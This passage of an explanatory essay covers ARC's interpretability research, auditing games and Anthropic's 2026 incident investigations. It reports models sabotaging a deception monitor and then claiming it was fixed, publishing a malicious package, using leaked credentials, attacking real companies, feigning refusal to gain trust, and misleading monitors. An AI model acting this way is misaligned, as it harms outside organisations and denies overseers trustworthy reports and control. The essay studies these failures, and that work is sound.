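The method does particularly well on rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, if an event is rarer than about 1 in 5,700, it is better to guess zero than to use the observed frequency. The method's typical error was below 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller. The server company needs this kind of estimate, which isn't subject to the 3/n limit on what clean tests can show.

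These estimates don't yet work for trained networks. In a random network, the higher cumulants are small enough to ignore, but training can make them matter. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer when only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of examples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

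### Trained networks with a few dozen weights

*AlgZoo* defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task. ARC's main examples are networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest network has 10 weights and chooses between two numbers. ARC's researchers divided its possible inputs into six regions and showed that it could make mistakes only in two thin slivers where the numbers are almost equal. From the shape of these slivers, they estimated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give an equally accurate estimate.

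They also test whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of surprising coincidence it relies on and comparing that number with how much selection training had to do to produce the network. For the smallest network, they checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights and made 4 comparisons, which count as one bit each. They also found two pairs of coefficients that agreed to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which count as 11 bits per pair. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. They think training plausibly did about that much selection, so they consider the network fully understood.

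The largest trained network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. They have also worked hard on one with 432 weights and 95.3% accuracy. They know roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do, and used what they learned to design a better network by hand. But most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and the researchers can't turn what they know into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC therefore doesn't count this as an explanation yet, though an interpretability researcher might well consider it a success.

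In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied with a summary of private work that calculates the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights and matches the sampled figure to six decimal places. The summary omits how much computation this took, and ARC's challenge is to match sampling with the same amount of computation.

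### What ARC says is missing

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though the principle depends on the word. Its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but an outsider couldn't use the principle to settle whether a particular estimator is mechanistic.

Another gap is in detecting good behaviour that happens for the wrong reasons. ARC hopes that if people know why a network usually does well, they can notice when it does well for a different reason. On the night when the backup light is stuck on green, such a method would detect that a working backup was no longer the reason the light was green. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection and thinks it would cure deceptive alignment. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that he can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else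 at ARC can either. ARC has mostly set the idea aside.

Cryptography provides a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that, if two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, people might be unable to work out from them how the network originally worked. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears. The server company couldn't do this with an agent that has already been trained, so the developer would have to plan for it before training began.

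ARC also has to describe the inputs a system will receive. Wu and colleagues could assume that inputs followed bell curves, but nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the network to fool people but nothing has shaped the world to do so. This is reasonable for homework questions but less so for the server agent, because some of its alerts may come from attackers who are trying to fool it.

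### Two bets and their odds

Christiano says that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the computation, and he gives this less than even odds. He draws some hope from the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations too.

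The second bet could fail if people have only the finished weights. The weights might be like a scrambled program, which one person can feasibly produce but others may have no feasible way to explain from its code alone. ARC's plan avoids this problem by building the explanation during training, when the algorithm searching for it has access to information about how each structure arose.

Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work unnecessary. He offers the project as a backup in case existing methods fail, and thinks there is a 20–30% chance that they will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. If ARC's approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

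### Facts that have no explanation

David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. His biggest worry is about facts that a network learned from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American politics, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include it as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it doesn't help with safety. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

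He also feared that the search for an explanation would focus on the wrong things. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards good explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's law of gravity before it got to anything deceptive.

Explanations that rely on goals are also a problem. We explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. If we allow the same kind of explanation for the server agent, we might say that the backups are safe because the agent is competent and wants them to be safe, but the company doesn't know whether that is true.

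Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC used to think it might have to accept some logical facts, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, without explanation. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation, and treats only facts about the outside data as given. It would also prefer those facts to be as simple as possible. For example, a network needs only a tiny set of weights to represent that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simple facts would count against assuming it.

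He also thinks the problem of what to spend effort on has largely gone away, because the explanation no longer has to be limited to certain questions. It should capture everything the network has learned, in about as much space as the weights take up, and leave unstructured details for the estimator to compute when it has more time. But ARC doesn't promise that if an AI system builds or hires another agent, the new agent will be safe.

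This is a good answer to the worry about Barack Obama if ARC can fully explain what happens inside a trained network. Christiano accepts that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. An ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate, which the plan requires. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the reply.

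### An explanation that no person can follow

ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be about as big as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. Instead of reading it, people would query the estimator and read the answers.

Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. If someone asked how likely the program was to win a particular game, the estimator would give a lower probability for the games it meant to lose, though it would never report that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, people could ask for the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. He expects that number to jump when a model starts trying to take over.

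An unreadable explanation of this kind requires more trust than an unreadable proof. The company doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a short program can check every step and reject the proof if any step is invalid. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check whether the explanation is true. Some true statements about a network may be impossible to check from the weights, for example that training tried many settings and happened to keep an unusual one. The estimator has to accept such statements from the explaining algorithm without checking them.

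So people would have to understand and trust the explaining algorithm and the estimator. That may be realistic, since both would work for many networks and researchers would have time to study them. Researchers could also compare the estimates with sampling wherever sampling works, as Wu and colleagues did with about 17 billion samples. For events too rare to sample, they would need a theorem. Even then, the principle implies accuracy only on average over contexts, and the version with an explaining algorithm also averages over training runs. The company has only one agent, and the estimator may do badly on the question the company cares about most.

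Someone also has to choose the question that the proof or estimate will answer. One commenter on Christiano's announcement argues that no fact about a network's computation determines what counts as serving people well. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, for example, people need to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken and who else it affected. ARC's researcher calls this the most neglected part of its work. The objection matters a great deal if the company wants to know whether the server agent does what staff would have wanted, but much less for the agent's data, because people can say what it means for a record to be gone.

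A question can also be precise and still not cover the danger. If an AI system took control so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing, the estimated chance of finding something wrong would stay low. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks this would achieve most of what ARC wants but is still far from foolproof.

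A trusted estimate might be enough for deciding when to halt the agent. If the estimator put the chance that tonight's command would destroy customer data at 1 in 40, staff could stop the agent without knowing why the risk was that high. ARC would handle repairs similarly, by training the network until the estimate was low enough. But as with a probe, gradient descent may find a blind spot in the estimator, and the estimate will then fall while the danger remains. Staff who suspected this couldn't read the explanation to find out why the estimate had fallen.

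## How could developers demonstrate their understanding to others?

Suppose the server agent's developer knows why the agent leaves the backups alone. The company that runs the agent still has only the developer's word for it, and so do the company's customers and insurers. The developer wants to sell the agent, has evidence nobody else has seen, and may sincerely overrate its own explanation. To demonstrate its understanding, it has to give outsiders something they can check without trusting the developer.

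### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model, such as a secret aim, and another team tries to find it. The first team can grade the investigation because it knows what the other team should find. Nobody can do this for an ordinary model, since nobody knows for certain what flaws it has. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective to study such audits, and later released an open replication.

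Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used a game to test the audits that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a lot of knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, told it to sabotage the company, let it plan in a private scratchpad, and recorded what it did. Then they deleted the instruction and the scratchpad from the records and trained the model on the rest, so that it learned to sabotage Anthropic without being told to. They made three saboteurs in roughly this way, along with two harmless models for comparison.

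An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results and classified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception. The saboteur made the program's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the program was fixed.

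The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs on its own. Its notes on individual conversations were almost always right, but it lost the evidence when it combined them. For example, if 5 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.02. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading high-scoring conversations himself.

Three catches out of three is a small sample, since an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. These saboteurs also had not been trained to hide from auditors. One considered in its written reasoning that a request might be a trap, and that refusing might earn it the trust it needed to do damage later. It refused, so only that reasoning revealed its intent. Treutlein and colleagues leave the study of models that hide their aims, or that do slightly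 worse work than they could, to future research.

Hubinger points out in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that these games evaluate the investigators' tools, not anyone's understanding of a particular model. Suppose an audit catches 90% of planted aims and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden aim, a clean audit lowers that to about 1.2%. But if the audit catches only 20% of the aims that arise in ordinary training, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8.6%. The game doesn't measure this second detection rate, which is the one the company needs. The company also wouldn't learn from a clean audit why its agent behaves well.

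### Explaining every past failure

After a conversation with Chris Olah of Anthropic, Hubinger suggested another standard, which doesn't need planted flaws. Whenever a model fails, its developer has to explain exactly why. Hubinger thought this standard would be fairly hard to meet, and that meeting it might be enough to prevent catastrophic failures later. He proposed it only for a world in which AI advances slowly enough for people to learn from recoverable failures.

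The developer can't choose which failures occur, so explaining them is harder to rig than a demonstration it designs itself. But it is easy to think of a plausible reason for a failure after it has happened, so the explanation needs testing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation "model forensics" and notes that researchers who have looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

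Anthropic's explanation became less benign as its largest investigation of 2026 went on. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

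In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

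To test whether Mythos 5 had acted on a sincere mistake, Anthropic's researchers edited what it had seen and reran it from points in the original record. Just before it committed to the upload, extra evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test in about 45% of reruns, with or without the evidence. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

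Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as part of the exercise. Adding a record of the company's registration barely changed how often it continued (69% before, 67% after). A banner saying access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the two models did similar things for different reasons, and warning either one that the target was real would have been a poor fix.

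These explanations are good by Woodward's standard because they identify changes that make a difference. They also showed that another model in the investigation was less likely to stop an attack than it had seemed. That model had stopped after recognising a real company, but when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

What Mythos 5 believed is still uncertain. Separate copies of the model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly made that judgment in only three cases. Natural language autoencoders detected signs of "this is real" at 19% of the actions where the model had described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic considers this result inconclusive on its own, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means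 for a model to hold a belief.

The explanation of the behaviour's origin is also partly conjecture. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, because staff found that one more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 worse. But it found no single root cause, and the milder biased reasoning it saw did not become more common as training went on.

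Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks taught its models to cheat. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In a simulation based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, the resulting model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. This is evidence that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it produced the PyPI incident.

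A developer can't explain failures it hasn't found. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which models had internet access. It later searched 481 million and found no further incidents as serious as the four it then knew about. But searching transcripts will miss failures that look like ordinary work.

The configuration mistake also would not explain an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the Institute disclosed the incident in August, its researchers were not yet sure at what point the agent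 had understood that it was acting in the real world.

As of September, Anthropic had not met the standard that Hubinger discussed with Olah. It had found the configuration mistake and tested several possible causes of what the models did next, but it couldn't explain exactly why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models. It had engaged METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and transcripts.

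### A safety case for the server agent

A safety case has to set out how its evidence supports its claim. An explanation can be part of that argument, and anyone who doubts the explanation can see what else in the argument depends on it.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

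A developer could argue that its system can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, or that the safeguards would stop it. An explanation of the system's aims would mainly support the second argument. Balesni and colleagues judged in 2024 that the science behind such arguments was too immature for them to be the core of a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues' imaginary company tolerated a 1 in 40,000 risk of harm from scheming. Suppose the server agent is certainly able to scheme, and the safeguards fail against a scheming agent 1 time in 200. The company then needs good reason to think that the agent has at most a 1 in 200 chance of scheming, since 1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000. Without that reason, it would have to assume that the agent will scheme, and the safeguards would have to fail 200 times less often.

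A short safety case for the agent might read:

A developer could argue in four steps that, over the next three months, the probability that its agent permanently destroys customer records is below 1 in 10,000. First, the agent can't reach the machine that copies all records every night. As evidence, the developer reports that outside testers tried to get in with the agent's permissions and failed. Second, staff can restore the records from the latest copy, as they do in a drill every week. Third, the agent won't destroy records created since the latest copy, even if it thinks nobody is watching. This step rests on an explanation of how the network chooses what to delete, supported by experiments that an outside team has repeated. Fourth, the chances of failure in the first three steps add up to less than 1 in 10,000, based on an estimate for each step that includes the chance that the explanation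 is wrong.

If the explanation in step 3 is wrong but the other steps hold, the company could lose up to a day's records. Copying the records every minute could reduce that loss, and might be cheaper than improving the explanation. But the strong claim also covers an agent that copies itself to outside machines, which no backup can undo. A safety case for the strong claim would therefore need much stronger barriers or a more reliable explanation.

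Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a detailed argument of this kind. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. A single blind spot could affect several of these lines of support. For instance, if models can recognise tests, this could distort both the current results and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

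How much outsiders can check depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's reviewers also had extensive non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who reads only the developer's argument can find a bad inference but may be unable to discover missing evidence.

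### Who has to do the understanding?

No one at the developer is likely to understand everything in the safety case. The person who knows how the network chooses folders may know nothing about the company's disks. An institution can still understand the whole if someone understands each part, someone checks how the parts fit together, and what they know reaches the people who make decisions.

That last condition can easily fail. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

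Much of the work is also too large for people to do themselves. In the search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to examine them at one minute each. Developers already rely on AI systems to find failures, run experiments and grade the results, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of its risk assessment.

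If the company doubts the server agent and asks a second AI system to explain it, the company needs a reason to trust the second system. A third system could check the second, but it would need checking too. Adding checkers helps only if they fail in different ways. Two checkers that each miss 10% of hidden aims will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they learned the same blind spot in training.

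An AI system's own account of its actions can also mislead the checker. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught Mythos 5 during the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the messages to the model, the monitor flagged about 50%. An AI explainer that took the server agent's stated reasons at face value could mislead the company in the same way.

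Developers can stop the regress by asking the AI explainer for something that people can check without trusting it, such as a proof. People can also test an explanation's predictions, as in the CHIVE experiments, if they can run the test safely. Neither method works for an explanation of what the agent would do with a real chance to escape control, unless someone can state the claim as a theorem.

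The company could also test the explainer on models with known flaws. These tests would have the same limits as auditing games, and a capable explainer might recognise that it is being tested and report honestly only then. Anthropic has released SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of transcripts designed to exploit monitors' blind spots, which makes such tests harder to pass. An older, weaker explainer would be less likely to deceive people deliberately, but a more capable agent could fool it more easily.

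People can also examine some of the evidence themselves, as Bowman did when he read the most suspicious conversations. They should choose some of the sample at random, because otherwise the AI system selects everything they see, and it may have ranked the most important conversation last. People would still rely on AI systems for nearly all of the work. Checks like these can give them good reasons to do so, but not the certainty that would end the regress.

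### What rules require

Tests, audits and incident reports can contribute to understanding, but a developer can supply them without being able to explain its model. The European Union's AI Act requires supervisors to understand a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, but a supervisor might meet even that requirement by knowing what the system can do and where it tends to fail, without knowing why.

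Article 73 of the same law deals with serious incidents. According to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, the article and its draft guidance cover what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to conduct the investigation that the law requires. Other laws may require more.

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. The claims about misalignment in the August 2026 report concern what the models can do, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic does not claim, in any of the eight main claims, that it can explain how its models produce their behaviour, although such an explanation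 could support several of them.

METR has proposed something closer to Hubinger's standard. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it closely. Such a rule would have to specify how far back an explanation must go. Otherwise, for the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a company could truthfully report that someone had misconfigured a network without investigating why the models continued after they got through.
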